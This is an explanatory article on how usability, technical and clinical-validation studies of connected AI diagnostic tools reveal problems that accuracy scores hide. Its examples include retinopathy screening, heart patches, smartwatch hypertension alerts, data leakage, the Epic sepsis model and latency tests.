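# What usability and clinical-validation studies show about connected AI diagnostic tools that accuracy scores do not

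## What a connected diagnostic tool is and what an accuracy score measures

A connected diagnostic tool is an AI diagnostic tool that uses a network to receive its input, run its computation or deliver its result. Examples include a chest patch that sends heart recordings to a remote server and an eye camera in a primary-care clinic that sends pictures to a data centre for grading. Questions about usability and clinical validation also apply to smartwatch features that warn the wearer of a possible illness.

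Makers and researchers usually describe these tools by their benchmark accuracy, meaning performance on a stored, labelled dataset with nobody using the tool. In usability studies, researchers watch the intended users work with the device and record where they go wrong. Clinical validation means showing that the tool's output does what the maker claims in the intended patients, users and setting. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Diagnosis in the Internet of Medical Things*, a survey of 260 publications, Aziz, Kaçmaz and Aladwani (2026) argue that diagnostic performance is a property of the whole pathway from measurement to clinical action, not of the classifier alone. Most of the research they reviewed stops at predictions on past data or at prototypes.

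### From the sensor to the decision

The pipeline is the chain from sensor through network and model to display, reader and clinical action. AEYE-DS, a program that looks for diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes), has a fairly simple pipeline. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a version for a handheld camera in April 2024, and the clearance file, FDA (2024), describes the steps. An operator photographs each eye. Software on the clinic's computer guides the operator and sends the chosen images over the internet to a server. The server checks whether the images are good enough, looks for more than mild disease, and returns "detected", "not detected" or "insufficient quality" to the clinic's screen. Somebody then has to tell the patient and, if the result is positive, arrange a visit to an eye specialist.

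The quality check matters because it can require repeat submissions, which take up clinic time that the sensitivity figure doesn't measure. In the two studies behind the clearance, the operators had never photographed an eye before, and the software allowed them up to six submissions per patient. They obtained gradable images from 99% of participants, but in the second study only 75% got a result on the first submission.

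Heart monitor data passes through more steps. The Zio AT, which the FDA cleared in October 2024, is a chest patch that records the heart's electrical activity for up to 14 days. According to the FDA (2024) file, it transmits an event when the patient presses a button or the device detects something unusual. The recording goes by Bluetooth to a gateway, then over the mobile phone network to the analysis software. After the wear period, the patient returns the patch and a monitoring centre analyses the full recording. If either wireless link fails to transmit an event, it may therefore not be discovered until days later.

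The analysis software, ZEUS, has a separate file, in which FDA (2026) describes a deep-learning model that labels heartbeats and rhythms, technicians who review and edit those labels, and a treating clinician who interprets the report and makes the diagnosis. The clinician therefore reads the model's output after a technician has corrected it, and the model's own score does not measure the accuracy of that corrected report. The manufacturer did no new clinical testing for either submission, relying instead on bench tests and on similarity to versions that the FDA had already cleared.

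Designers can also run the computation on the device, on a nearby gateway or local server, or in the cloud. Aziz and colleagues describe the trade-off. A model close to the patient produces results quickly and keeps working when the connection drops, but shrinking it to fit a small memory may reduce its sensitivity. A cloud server can run a much larger model but depends on the network. Computation speed is easy to overrate. One heart model in their survey runs in 8.1 milliseconds on a microcontroller, but the patient also waits for the recording to finish, for the transmission and for somebody to look at the result.

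A connected diagnostic tool can have several users. A nurse may hold the camera, a technician may edit the trace and a doctor may sign the report, while the patient wears the patch, presses its button and posts it back. With the Apple Watch's hypertension alert, the patient both operates the tool and reads the result. Apple (2025) explains that the feature takes a 60-second optical reading of blood flow about every two hours, keeps readings taken while the wearer is awake and sitting still, averages the resulting risk scores over 30 days and compares the average with a threshold. The wearer then either gets a notification or does not, and decides whether to act.

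### What the scores mean

Every accuracy measure compares the tool's answers with a reference standard, the test or expert judgement that the investigators treat as correct. For AEYE-DS, a professional photographer took further images of each participant and an independent reading centre graded them. For the watch, the reference standard was the average of participants' home blood pressure readings, taken with an arm cuff twice a day for 30 days.

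A weak reference standard can make a score nearly meaningless. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) examined 44 studies of AI that looks for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 34 of them, the reference standard was somebody's reading of the same image the AI saw, or the reviewers could not establish where it came from. One commercial platform had a sensitivity of 92.3% against readers of the same image, but 47.9% against three-dimensional scans that experts read without seeing the AI's answer. The two evaluations may have differed in other ways, but a lower sensitivity against the scans is expected because an ordinary dental X-ray misses much of the disease. In a study of human cadavers, a single digital X-ray view showed only 27% of the lesions that tissue examination confirmed.

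Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the tool does not flag. In Apple's validation study, the watch notified 241 of 585 participants with hypertension, a sensitivity of 41.2%, and did not notify 1,179 of 1,278 without it, a specificity of 92.3%. Accuracy in the narrow sense, the share of all results that are correct, was 76%. A watch that never notified anyone would have scored 69%, or 99% if only 1% of the participants had hypertension.

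A diagnostic tool usually reaches a yes-or-no answer by comparing a score with a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more ill people but also wrongly flags more healthy ones. Apple set its threshold to favour specificity. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

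The AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant and has an AUC of 0.91. Dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but doctors who followed the new numbers would withhold advanced surgery from women who almost certainly have cancer. Checking the model's calibration, the match between predicted and observed risk, would reveal the error. If a model gives 100 patients a risk of 0.2 and 20 of them turn out to have the condition, it is well calibrated at that level.

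Even if a model ranks patients well and is well calibrated, whether to use it depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. For the ovarian model, a threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for every patient with cancer who correctly gets one. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians in different countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable.

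### The same tool among different people

A patient with a positive result wants to know how likely it is that they are ill. That is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the condition, and it is easy to confuse with sensitivity. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* gives the example of a blood test that is positive in about 86% of patients with prostate cancer. It does not follow that 86% of those with a positive test have cancer. The answer depends on prevalence, the share of the tested people who are ill:

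positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If half the people tested are ill, a tool with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity has a positive predictive value of 95%, meaning that 95% of its alerts are correct. Suppose the same tool, with the same sensitivity and specificity, is used on 1,000 people of whom 1% are ill. On average, it raises 9.5 true alerts among the 10 ill people and 49.5 false alerts among the 990 healthy people. Only 9.5 of the 59 alerts, or about 16%, are correct.

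A prevalence of 1% is ordinary in screening. *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening* cites population studies from Taiwan in which 0.9% to 2.2% of people had a mouth lesion that was highly suspicious or needed referral. Benchmarks may instead contain equal numbers of ill and healthy cases.

The AEYE-DS studies show the effect at a moderate prevalence of about 12%. Sensitivity was 92% in the first study and 93% in the second, and specificity was 94% and 89%. The positive predictive values were 68% and 53%, so nearly half of the positive results in the second study were false. If half the participants had been ill, the second study's sensitivity and specificity would have produced a positive predictive value of about 89%.

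Prevalence also affects how likely a person who gets no alert is to have the condition. The University of Utah's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch's Ability* (2026) describes an analysis that applied Apple's error rates to a national health survey of American adults.

| Adults with no known hypertension | Chance of hypertension beforehand | After an alert | After no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
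| 60 and over | 45% | 81% | 34% |

A third of the older wearers who get no alert from the watch would still have high blood pressure. These figures were calculated without following actual watch owners. The percentages for both age groups match what Apple's overall sensitivity and specificity give, but Apple found lower sensitivity and higher specificity in people under 60, so the true values for each group probably differ somewhat.

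### Monitoring, screening, diagnosis and decision support

The harm a false alert can do depends on what the alert triggers. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* reports that AI for detecting bleeding in the brain has a positive predictive value of about 50% to 61% among unselected emergency patients. That is tolerable if an alert only moves a scan up the radiologist's queue, but it would be dangerous if an alert started treatment.

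Aziz and colleagues separate the roles that a connected tool can play, and complain that reviews often lump them together as "prediction" or "smart healthcare". The evidence that each role calls for differs:

| Role | What the tool does | Evidence that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Records a measurement over time and may flag unusual stretches | Share of time with usable data, false alerts per patient per day, delay before an alert |
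| Screening | Picks out people who should have a confirmatory test | Positive predictive value at the real prevalence, and whether flagged people get that test |
| Diagnosis | Estimates whether a condition is present, or its type or severity | Agreement with an independent reference standard, including in patients whose illness looks similar |
| Decision support | Gives a clinician information for a decision | Quality of the clinician's decisions with the tool and without it |

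One product can fall under several of these headings. ZEUS, for example, analyses a monitor's output and supports a doctor's decision. Its maker says it is not meant to detect life-threatening events that need an urgent response. The National Academy of Medicine's *Meeting the Moment* also distinguishes assistive tools, where a human takes part in the analysis and decision, from autonomous ones, which work independently. ZEUS is assistive, while AEYE-DS is nearer the autonomous end because no specialist looks at the photographs before the result appears.

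Companies and researchers can also disagree about what to call a tool. Apple writes that its feature is "unlike a screening or diagnostic test" because it works passively in the background. In the survey analysis, researchers nevertheless evaluated it as a tool for population screening. Their description of its effect is more useful, since the feature divides people without a diagnosis into those it prompts to check their blood pressure and those it does not. The researchers worry that some people in the second group will take the lack of an alert as reassurance and not check their blood pressure with a cuff.

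### How losses build up along the pipeline

Suppose 1,000 people with a condition use a connected tool. The figures below are illustrative, and each applies only to people for whom the previous step succeeded.

| Step | Chance of success | People left | Studies that can measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor captures a usable signal | 0.90 | 900 | Technical tests, usability tests, silent trials |
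| The model flags the condition | 0.95 | 855 | Accuracy studies, silent trials |
| The network delivers the result | 0.97 | 829 | Technical tests, failure reports |
| Somebody reads it in time | 0.85 | 705 | Observation in working clinics |
| That person acts on it correctly | 0.90 | 634 | Usability tests, experiments on users |

About 63% of true cases lead to the right action with a tool whose advertised sensitivity is 95%. A benchmark measures only the model's performance, even when the dataset has none of the faults that inflate scores. Silent trials, in which the tool runs on live patient data while staff cannot see its output, add evidence about the signal and the model but not the reader. A randomised trial compares patients' outcomes with and without the tool, so it covers every step, though it may not show which step failed.

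A model with 100% sensitivity would raise the total from 63% to 67%. Keeping the current model but increasing the share of results that somebody reads in time from 0.85 to 0.95 would raise the total further, to 71%.

In practice, rates from separate studies cannot simply be multiplied together, because each study has its own patients and exclusions. Apple, for example, enrolled 2,229 people and analysed 1,863 of them, or 84%. The rest had too little watch or cuff data or had seriously departed from the study's protocol, so the 84% reflects more than how often the watch captures a usable signal.

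The steps also affect one another. A maker can raise sensitivity by lowering the threshold, but this also creates more false alerts for the person who has to find the true ones. At 1% prevalence, that person already opens 59 alerts to find nine or ten ill patients, and is likely to open them more slowly as the number grows.

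## Accuracy studies on stored data

*Neuro-fuzzy systems in internet of medical things* (Chilipa and Nyirenda, 2026) reviews 55 journal articles on AI for connected medical devices. Of these, 47 report accuracy, six give a figure for latency or processing time, and none reports energy or memory use. Chilipa and Nyirenda could not tell from 34 of the articles whether the model runs on the device, on a nearby server or in the cloud.

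The articles also report diagnostic performance incompletely. Twenty-one report sensitivity and 17 report specificity, so at most 17 report both. For the remaining 38 or more, a reader cannot calculate the positive predictive value at a clinic's own prevalence. Fourteen articles report this value, calling it precision, but only for the prevalence in their dataset.

The review covers only neuro-fuzzy systems, which combine a neural network with rules such as "if blood pressure is high and the patient is old, risk is high". In these rules, a reading can be partly high rather than simply high or normal. Papers on other types of model might have better reporting, so it would be useful to compare the counts with those from reviews that selected papers differently.

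Locharoenrat (2026), in *IoMT–Fog–Cloud-based AI frameworks for chronic disease diagnosis*, focuses on six systems for diabetes and heart disease that divide the work between the cloud and "fog" servers close to the patient. Their accuracies run from about 89.5% to 99.1%, with the highest coming from a mix of real and synthetic heart-disease records. None of the six papers states how its model was validated, four of the systems ran only as simulations, and a journal has since retracted one of the papers. These papers report network measurements more often than the neuro-fuzzy ones, but only because Locharoenrat required at least one for inclusion.

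### What "19 of 153" means

Reviews can also make the evidence sound more clinical than it is. Elhanashi and Saponara (2026), in *Intelligent Real-Time Healthcare and Biomedical Monitoring Systems*, write that only 19 of 153 papers in an earlier review of wearable heart monitoring met the criteria for "genuinely real-time, clinically validated deployment". The earlier review, *AI-Driven Real-Time Monitoring of Cardiovascular Conditions With Wearable Devices* (Abedi, Verma and colleagues, 2025), had no such criterion. It required researchers to have collected wearable data from adult participants and analysed it with AI, in real time or nearly so, to detect or predict a heart condition.

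Even a careful clinical study would therefore be excluded if its software analysed the recordings afterwards. The reviewers also excluded 82 papers, some at the earlier abstract screening, because the researchers had not collected data from their own participants. Most of those papers had tested a model on public datasets.

In the 19 studies that passed, someone wore the device while the software was running, but this did not amount to clinical validation. Three of the studies took place in people's homes, seven gave no demographic details, and most either lasted a day or a single session or did not give a duration. The 12 that reported how many people took part had between 2 and 350 participants.

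*Machine Learning for Cardiovascular Outcomes From Wearable Data*, a review by Naseri Jahfari, Tax and colleagues (2022), found that 27 of 55 studies used only benchmark datasets and that none had built its model into a health care system. One dataset appeared in 18 studies. Heavy reuse is a problem even if every team follows good practice, because researchers keep the designs that score highly on the shared test data and drop the others. Some of the designs they keep will fit peculiarities of that dataset rather than the disease.

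### The same patient in training and test data

Developers normally divide a dataset in two, train the model on one part and test it on the other. The test is fair only if the second part resembles the data the model will be used on, which for most diagnostic tools comes from people who were not in the training data. Researchers call it data leakage when information about the test cases reaches the model during development.

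The MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, which dates from around 1980, has 48 recordings containing roughly 100,000 labelled beats. If a researcher splits the beats at random into training and test sets, nearly every patient contributes beats to both. Consecutive beats from one heart look much alike, so the model can score well by recognising the patient. *A Systematic Review of ECG Arrhythmia Classification* (2025) recommends assigning each patient to only one set. *Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks as Lightweight Hardware Classifiers* (2026) describes the usual way to do this, which puts 22 recordings in each set. This split still has a small leak, because recording 201 is in the training set and recording 202, from the same man, is in the test set.

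*DeepArrhythmia* (2026) measures the difference by testing one neural network design both ways. The leukaemia comparison in the table comes from *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026), which classified images of blood cells.

| Task and measure | Patients on both sides | Patients kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Early beats from the upper heart, sensitivity | 90.0% | 9.7% |
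| Fusion beats (a normal and an abnormal beat merged), sensitivity | 87.5% | 0.5% |
| Leukaemia in cell images, AUC | 0.920 | 0.880 |

The share of early beats that the heartbeat model detects falls from nine in ten to one in ten. This result comes from one model and concerns rare types of beat, for which a few patients supply many of the examples. The leukaemia models' scores fell much less, perhaps because they used fixed image features that did not adapt to individual patients during training. Readers have no standard correction to apply to a score from a leaky split.

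In imaging studies, too, data from one patient can end up in both the training and test sets. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) cites an experiment in which Yağış and colleagues cut brain scans into slices and split the slices at random between the two sets. Test accuracy for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease rose by 29% to 55% across four datasets, because neighbouring slices of one brain are nearly identical. In eye screening, images of a patient's left eye may be in the training data and images of the right eye in the test data.

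Leakage can also occur before the split. Suppose a dataset has few ill patients, and the researcher creates artificial ones by blending pairs of real ones. If the researcher splits the data afterwards, a blend made partly from a test patient can end up in the training data. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* advises researchers to use only the training data for this kind of resampling, and for selecting features, scaling and filling in missing values.

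Researchers have known about these problems for years, but some still split data in the old ways, partly to compare their results with earlier ones. *HAT-ECG*, a recent heartbeat classifier, splits by beat for that purpose and then adds a second test on unseen patients. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* notes that some studies describe a split by date or by recording without stating whether a returning patient could appear in both the training and test data. Naseri Jahfari and colleagues' 2022 review of wearable heart studies found only eight that kept each person's data together during cross-validation, in which different parts of the data take turns as the test set.

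Splitting by beat is reasonable for tools that are meant to adapt to each wearer, with a few of the wearer's own beats used for training and the rest for testing. But then somebody has to label those first beats for every new patient, and the clinic should know that before it buys the tool.

Splitting data by patient also shows how small many datasets are. *From Motion Artifacts to Clinical Insight* splits the MIT-BIH data by recording, which leaves seven recordings for the final test. These recordings contain thousands of beats, but the sample size for testing whether the model works on new people is about seven.

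### Selection, thresholds and shortcuts

Even a dataset free of leakage can be easier to classify than recordings from everyday clinic use, partly because researchers remove recordings they cannot read. If 15 of 100 ill patients have unusable recordings and a model flags 81 of the other 85, its reported sensitivity is 95%, but it has found only 81% of the ill patients. The stored-data test of an eye-screening system that nurses later used in Thailand included only gradable images. Abedi and colleagues describe heart-monitoring systems that analyse the signal only when movement does not disturb it, so the systems' scores don't cover a wearer who is walking about. The standard MIT-BIH split leaves out four recordings that contain pacemaker beats, so its results cannot support use in people with pacemakers.

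The choice of patients matters as much as the choice of recordings. Suppose a model catches 95% of advanced cases and 60% of early ones. Its sensitivity would be 95% on a dataset of advanced cases, but 74% in a clinic where 60 of every 100 ill patients have early disease. Specificity is also overstated if the comparison group is too healthy, because the people a doctor wants to test usually have symptoms. Naseri Jahfari and colleagues identified 14 wearable studies that collected their own data and included people with a normal heart rhythm. Eight of these studies took the normal recordings from healthy people.

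Accuracy overstates how well a model performs when one class is much larger than the others, as with the imaginary watch that never notified anyone. In the MIT-BIH test data used by *TransECG-SSL* (2026), a program that called every beat normal would be 85.2% accurate. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its sensitivities for the five types of beat, would be 20%, which is no better than guessing.

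Researchers often respond by rebalancing the data, which can help a model learn a rare class but also changes what its probabilities mean. If 1% of patients are ill and the developer rebalances the training data to half ill and half healthy, a model that is perfectly calibrated on the rebalanced data will give a risk of 90% to patients whose true risk in the clinic is about 8%. The developer can correct for this, but only by checking calibration at the real prevalence. If the developer also rebalances the test data, the accuracy and precision measured on them do not apply to the clinic either.

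A less obvious way to raise a score is to choose the threshold after seeing the test results. Suppose a test set has ten ill patients and a threshold of 0.5 catches eight of them. The other two scored 0.46 and 0.48, so the developer lowers the threshold to 0.45 and reports a sensitivity of 100%. The next ten ill patients will have different scores, and the new threshold may miss some of them. Choosing the best of several models by their results on the test data has the same effect. Developers can avoid both problems by fixing the model and the threshold before anyone looks at the test results.

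Splitting the data by patient does not prevent shortcuts, in which a model relies on something that occurs alongside the disease in the dataset but has nothing to do with the disease itself. If all the pneumonia X-rays came from a ward with a portable machine and all the healthy ones from an outpatient department, a model could score highly by recognising the machine. Testing the model on new patients from the same two places would not reveal the error. Aziz and colleagues warn that models for connected devices may rely on the sensor, site or care setting in this way. The best check is to test the model on data from somewhere else.

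### One paper in detail

*SmartEdge* (Hennebelle, Buyya and colleagues, 2025) describes an "end-to-end" system that predicts diabetes using small computers near the patient, with cloud servers as an alternative. It is a fairly typical example of research on connected diagnosis, and it gives enough detail to check.

The data come from the Pima Indians Diabetes Database, a public set of 768 records of women of Pima heritage that researchers have used since the 1980s. Each record has eight inputs: number of pregnancies, glucose level, diastolic blood pressure, skin-fold thickness, insulin, body mass index, a score for family history, and age. The patient's device in SmartEdge, a blood pressure monitor, can supply one of the eight. The glucose level is measured two hours after a sugary drink, a test doctors also use to diagnose diabetes, so a clinic that had the inputs would already have much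 of the information needed for a diagnosis. The paper does not compare the models with the glucose reading alone.

The researchers removed the 30% of patients whose records had missing values, which left 537, exactly a third of whom had diabetes. They used 70% of these records for training, 10% for tuning and 20%, or about 107 people, for testing. With a test set that small, a measured accuracy of 81% is compatible with a true accuracy of roughly 73% to 88%.

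The main claim is that letting several models vote improves accuracy by 5% over a single model. The best voting combination reached 80.9%. That is about five points above the average of the four single models reported, but only three above the best of them, logistic regression. Always answering "no diabetes" would have scored 67%.

The other scores are more revealing. For every model, the figure for recall is identical to the AUC. Recall usually means sensitivity, and there is no reason for it to equal the AUC six times in a row. The likely explanation is that both are the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is what the AUC becomes if someone calculates it from yes-or-no answers instead of risk scores. In that case, and if a third of the test patients had diabetes, two equations give the missing figures:

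accuracy = ⅓ × sensitivity + ⅔ × specificity

recall = ½ × sensitivity + ½ × specificity

The last two columns below are calculated from these equations.

| Model | Accuracy | Recall and AUC | Implied sensitivity | Implied specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 77.8% | 71.0% | 51% | 91% |
| Random forest | 77.2% | 72.5% | 58% | 87% |
| Gradient boosting | 76.7% | 72.4% | 60% | 85% |
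| Decision tree | 70.4% | 66.8% | 56% | 77% |
| Vote: support vector machine, decision tree, logistic regression | 80.9% | 69.8% | 37% | 103% |
| Vote: random forest, support vector machine, logistic regression | 78.4% | 73.3% | 58% | 89% |

Five of the rows make sense, and their precision figures also fit this reading. They imply that the models miss between 40% and 49% of people with diabetes, which an accuracy of 78% does not show. The row with the highest accuracy implies a specificity above 100%, which is impossible. The row could be right if that vote was tested on a group with fewer diabetic patients than the others, but then the comparison behind the paper's main claim would be unfair.

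The system measurements have similar gaps. Response time was about 55 milliseconds when the job went straight to the coordinating computer or the cloud, and it rose when the coordinating computer first had to check how busy several others were. The input was a file of stored records, not a live sensor, so the figure leaves out the time it takes to collect the measurements, including the two-hour glucose test. The conclusion also mentions power consumption and a successful application to heart disease, but the results include neither.

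A clinic considering SmartEdge would not know how it performs in men or in other populations, or how it handles missing measurements, which affected 30% of the original patients. It is also unclear what a positive result means, since the paper describes the output in one place as whether the patient has diabetes and in another as whether they will have it. The experiment is still useful as engineering because it shows that small, cheap computers can share the work and return an answer quickly.

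### Testing the model somewhere else

External validation addresses some of these doubts by testing a finished model on data from places or times not used to build it. One inexpensive version uses a second public dataset. *A New AFIB Detection Method with Deep Neural Networks* (2026), for example, describes training a detector of atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm, on one heart database and testing it on another, then swapping the two. The training and test data then share no patients and come from different recording conditions. Both datasets may still be cleaner than recordings from a clinic.

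A hospital can also test a model on its own past patients. *The Challenge Dataset* (Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues, 2022) describes such a test at a community hospital group in Ontario. The team assembled 410 chest X-rays, 250 chosen at random and the rest chosen to be difficult: poor-quality images, urgent findings, unusual findings and images with only one abnormality. They ran four models that sort normal X-rays from abnormal ones. Sensitivity was 20.7% below the developers' figures and specificity 10.5% below. Performance was even worse on the urgent, unusual and single findings. *The Challenge Dataset* also cites a COVID-19 X-ray model whose AUC fell by 30 points when other researchers moved it from one public dataset to another.

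The best-known disappointing external validation tested a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, whose electronic records many American hospitals use, supplied the model, which repeatedly calculated each inpatient's risk from the data in the record. Hospitals had adopted it widely by the time Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, which examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system, 7% of them involving sepsis. The model's AUC in Michigan was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents.

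At the threshold Wong and colleagues examined, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 33% of the patients with sepsis and had a specificity of 83%. It would have raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and 12% of those alerts would have been correct. To estimate how often an alert would have given doctors new information, the researchers counted the flagged patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly. There were 183, or 7% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Most of the other patients it flagged were already getting treatment, so even a correct alert often added little. The AUC does not reflect this, because it counts a patient already known to be ill the same as one everyone has missed.

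These numbers are for the first version of the model at one health system. Epic revised the model in 2022 and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own data before use. Local training should help with differences between patient populations, but it also means that two hospitals with the same product may be running different models. A good result at one hospital is then weaker evidence about the other, so each hospital needs to test its own model.

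### What good work on stored data establishes

A retrospective study that uses patients not in the training data, a sound reference standard, a fixed threshold and data from another site can show that a model distinguishes ill people from healthy ones when it gets usable input. This is worth knowing first, because a readable display and a fast network cannot make up for a model that fails to distinguish them. Stored data also let researchers compare several models on the same cases, which is far more informative than comparing scores between papers. Elhanashi and Saponara list accuracies from 91% to 99.5% for heart-rhythm models, but the datasets and rhythm definitions differ, so the model with 99.5% is not necessarily the best.

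Archives are especially valuable for rare conditions. Sanayei and colleagues calculated how many cases a hospital needs to check a developer's claim about sensitivity. If the expected sensitivity is 95%, the hospital needs 68 people with the condition for good evidence that the true figure is above 85%, and 203 for good evidence that it is above 90%. At a prevalence of 1%, a study of new patients would have to enrol about 6,800 people to find 68 cases, and about 20,300 to find 203. A hospital with a searchable archive can look for cases among the patients it has already diagnosed.

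Testing on stored data can also find dangerous failures while no patient depends on the result. When radiologists in Ontario reviewed the models' mistakes one by one, they found a missed pneumomediastinum, which is air leaking into the centre of the chest and can be an emergency. In an average score, it would have been one error among many. The whole test required about 1% of the roughly 40,000 chest X-rays the hospital group takes each year.

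## Technical tests of delay and reliability

A model that detects a condition reliably in stored recordings may still produce a result too late. Aziz and colleagues recommend that researchers report the model's computing time, the delay of the whole pathway, and what happens when part of the pathway fails. Engineers can measure most of this without patients by sending test messages through the pipeline, increasing the load and deliberately breaking connections.

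### Where the clock starts and stops

End-to-end latency is the time from a request or measurement until the result appears on a screen. Clinical delay is longer. It lasts from the event in the patient until a person acts on it. Suppose a heart patch sends its recording in 30-second blocks, and a technician checks each alert before phoning a doctor, who acts at once. The times below are illustrative.

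| Step | Time | Share of clinical delay |
|---|---|---|
| The patch fills its buffer | 30 s | 3.2% |
| The recording uploads | 5 s | 0.5% |
| The recording waits in the server's queue | 2 s | 0.2% |
| The model runs | 0.2 s | 0.02% |
| A technician reviews the alert | 10 min | 64% |
| The technician reaches the doctor | 5 min | 32% |
| Total | 15 min 37 s | |

The maker of this patch could truthfully advertise a delay of 0.2 seconds for the model alone, 7.2 seconds from the start of the upload, or 37.2 seconds from the event. Making the model ten times faster would save less than 0.2 seconds, while halving the technician's review time would save five minutes.

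Papers often don't state when their delay measurements begin and end. Locharoenrat found this information for none of the six fog and cloud systems for diabetes and heart disease. Some papers in the wider review reported end-to-end delay and others reported the processing time at one layer, so a system with a lower reported time may not be faster.

Timing a message across several devices also requires synchronized clocks. If the patch's clock runs 20 seconds ahead of the server's, a 37-second delay will be measured as 17 seconds.

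### Why averages hide the slow cases

Suppose a system sends 1,000 alerts, of which 980 arrive in two seconds and 20 take ten minutes. The average delay is about 14 seconds, although no alert took close to 14 seconds. The median (the time within which half the alerts arrive) and the 95th percentile (the time within which 95% arrive) are both two seconds. Of these measures, only the 99th percentile, at ten minutes, shows the long delays.

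If those 20 alerts never arrived, the average would improve to two seconds, because a lost message has no arrival time to include. Testers therefore need to report the failure rate (the share of requests that get no valid answer) alongside the delays. They should also check whether the slow or missing alerts belong to the same few patients. A 2% failure rate could mean that everyone occasionally loses a message, or that one patient with poor reception at home has almost no monitoring.

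### A load test of a sepsis system

A system that answers one user quickly may slow down when many people use it at once. *SepsisAI Orchestrator* (Ospitia, Sanabria and García-Henao, 2026) measured this for a platform that estimates intensive-care patients' risk of sepsis. When a clinician selects a patient on a dashboard, the software fetches that patient's record from a database and a model returns a risk score.

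The researchers ran the whole platform on one workstation and used a load-testing program to simulate 50, 100 and 1,000 clinicians requesting scores. They wanted 95% of requests to take less than 500 milliseconds and fewer than 1% to fail. They first split the requests among three copies of the model, then added more copies at the highest load.

| Simulated users | Copies of the model | Average (ms) | 95th percentile (ms) | Slowest (ms) | Failed |
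|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 29 | 89 | 210 | 0% |
| 100 | 3 | 119 | 259 | 520 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1,471 | 3,300 | 8,540 | 17.4% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 821 | 1,530 | 4,210 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 12 | 706 | 1,410 | 3,990 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 24 | 749 | 1,580 | 5,050 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 48 | 798 | 1,860 | 5,910 | 0% |

The platform met both targets with 50 and 100 users. With 1,000 users, running extra copies eliminated the failures but never brought the 95th-percentile delay below 500 milliseconds. Twelve copies worked best because the workstation's processor can run 12 threads at once. Beyond 12, the copies competed for processor time, so a hospital that adds copies without buying more hardware could slow its system down.

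Load tests usually report throughput too, the number of requests a system completes per second. Ospitia and colleagues list it among their measures but give only the amount of data transferred. With three copies, 1,000 users received 1.7 times as much data as 50 users. If the test runs were equally long, the platform was close to its limit.

The paper does not make clear what a clinician would have seen when a request failed. It reports a 17.4% failure rate but also describes all the responses as valid, so some of the "failures" may have been late answers. This matters because a clinician can retry after an error message but may not notice a missing score.

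The test used simulated clinicians and patient records from a public archive, but it measured real delays in working software. These measurements exclude any delay from a hospital network, and they start only when the dashboard requests a score, after the patient's data have reached the database. The dashboard refreshes every ten seconds, but the archive contains hourly measurements. If a ward also took measurements hourly, a patient who deteriorated just after one could wait nearly an hour before the model had new data to analyse.

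### Lost data and lost connections

Networks divide data into small packets, some of which go missing. Many systems resend lost packets, which adds delay, while others carry on without them, which leaves gaps in the recording. Testers can discard a known share of packets and measure both effects. They should also run the model on the damaged recordings, since it might classify a gap in a heart trace as a pause in the heartbeat.

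When the connection fails completely, a device can use store-and-forward, keeping its data until the network returns. This prevents data loss but can delay new alerts. Suppose a patch loses its connection for an hour and can then upload four times as fast as it records. If it sends the oldest data first, it will take 15 minutes to send the stored hour before it can send any data on a dangerous heart rhythm that begins as the connection returns. A good test therefore simulates an emergency while the patch is still uploading stored data and checks whether it sends the emergency data first.

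The test should also continue until the device's memory is full, to find out which data the device discards. Heart monitors have failed to transmit in ordinary use, so testers need to check that someone receives a warning when data stop arriving. Otherwise, staff may take the absence of alerts to mean that the patient is well.

### Edge or cloud

Running the model at the edge, meaning on the device or on a computer near the patient, shortens the distance data has to travel. Mangala, Rangwala and colleagues compared the edge with the cloud for messages of different sizes in *Differential Privacy for Secure Machine Learning in Healthcare IoT-Cloud Systems* (2025).

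| Message | Size (KB) | Edge (ms) | Cloud (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency message | 1 | 15.4 | 123.2 |
| Vital signs | 10 | 26.8 | 193.5 |
| Heart recording | 50 | 42.9 | 248.1 |
| Radiology image | 1,024 | 158.7 | 476.3 |
| Batch of data | 5,120 | 421.3 | 897.6 |

Edge computing was eight times faster than the cloud for the smallest message but only about twice as fast for the largest, partly because the cloud's more powerful computers offset some of the delay.

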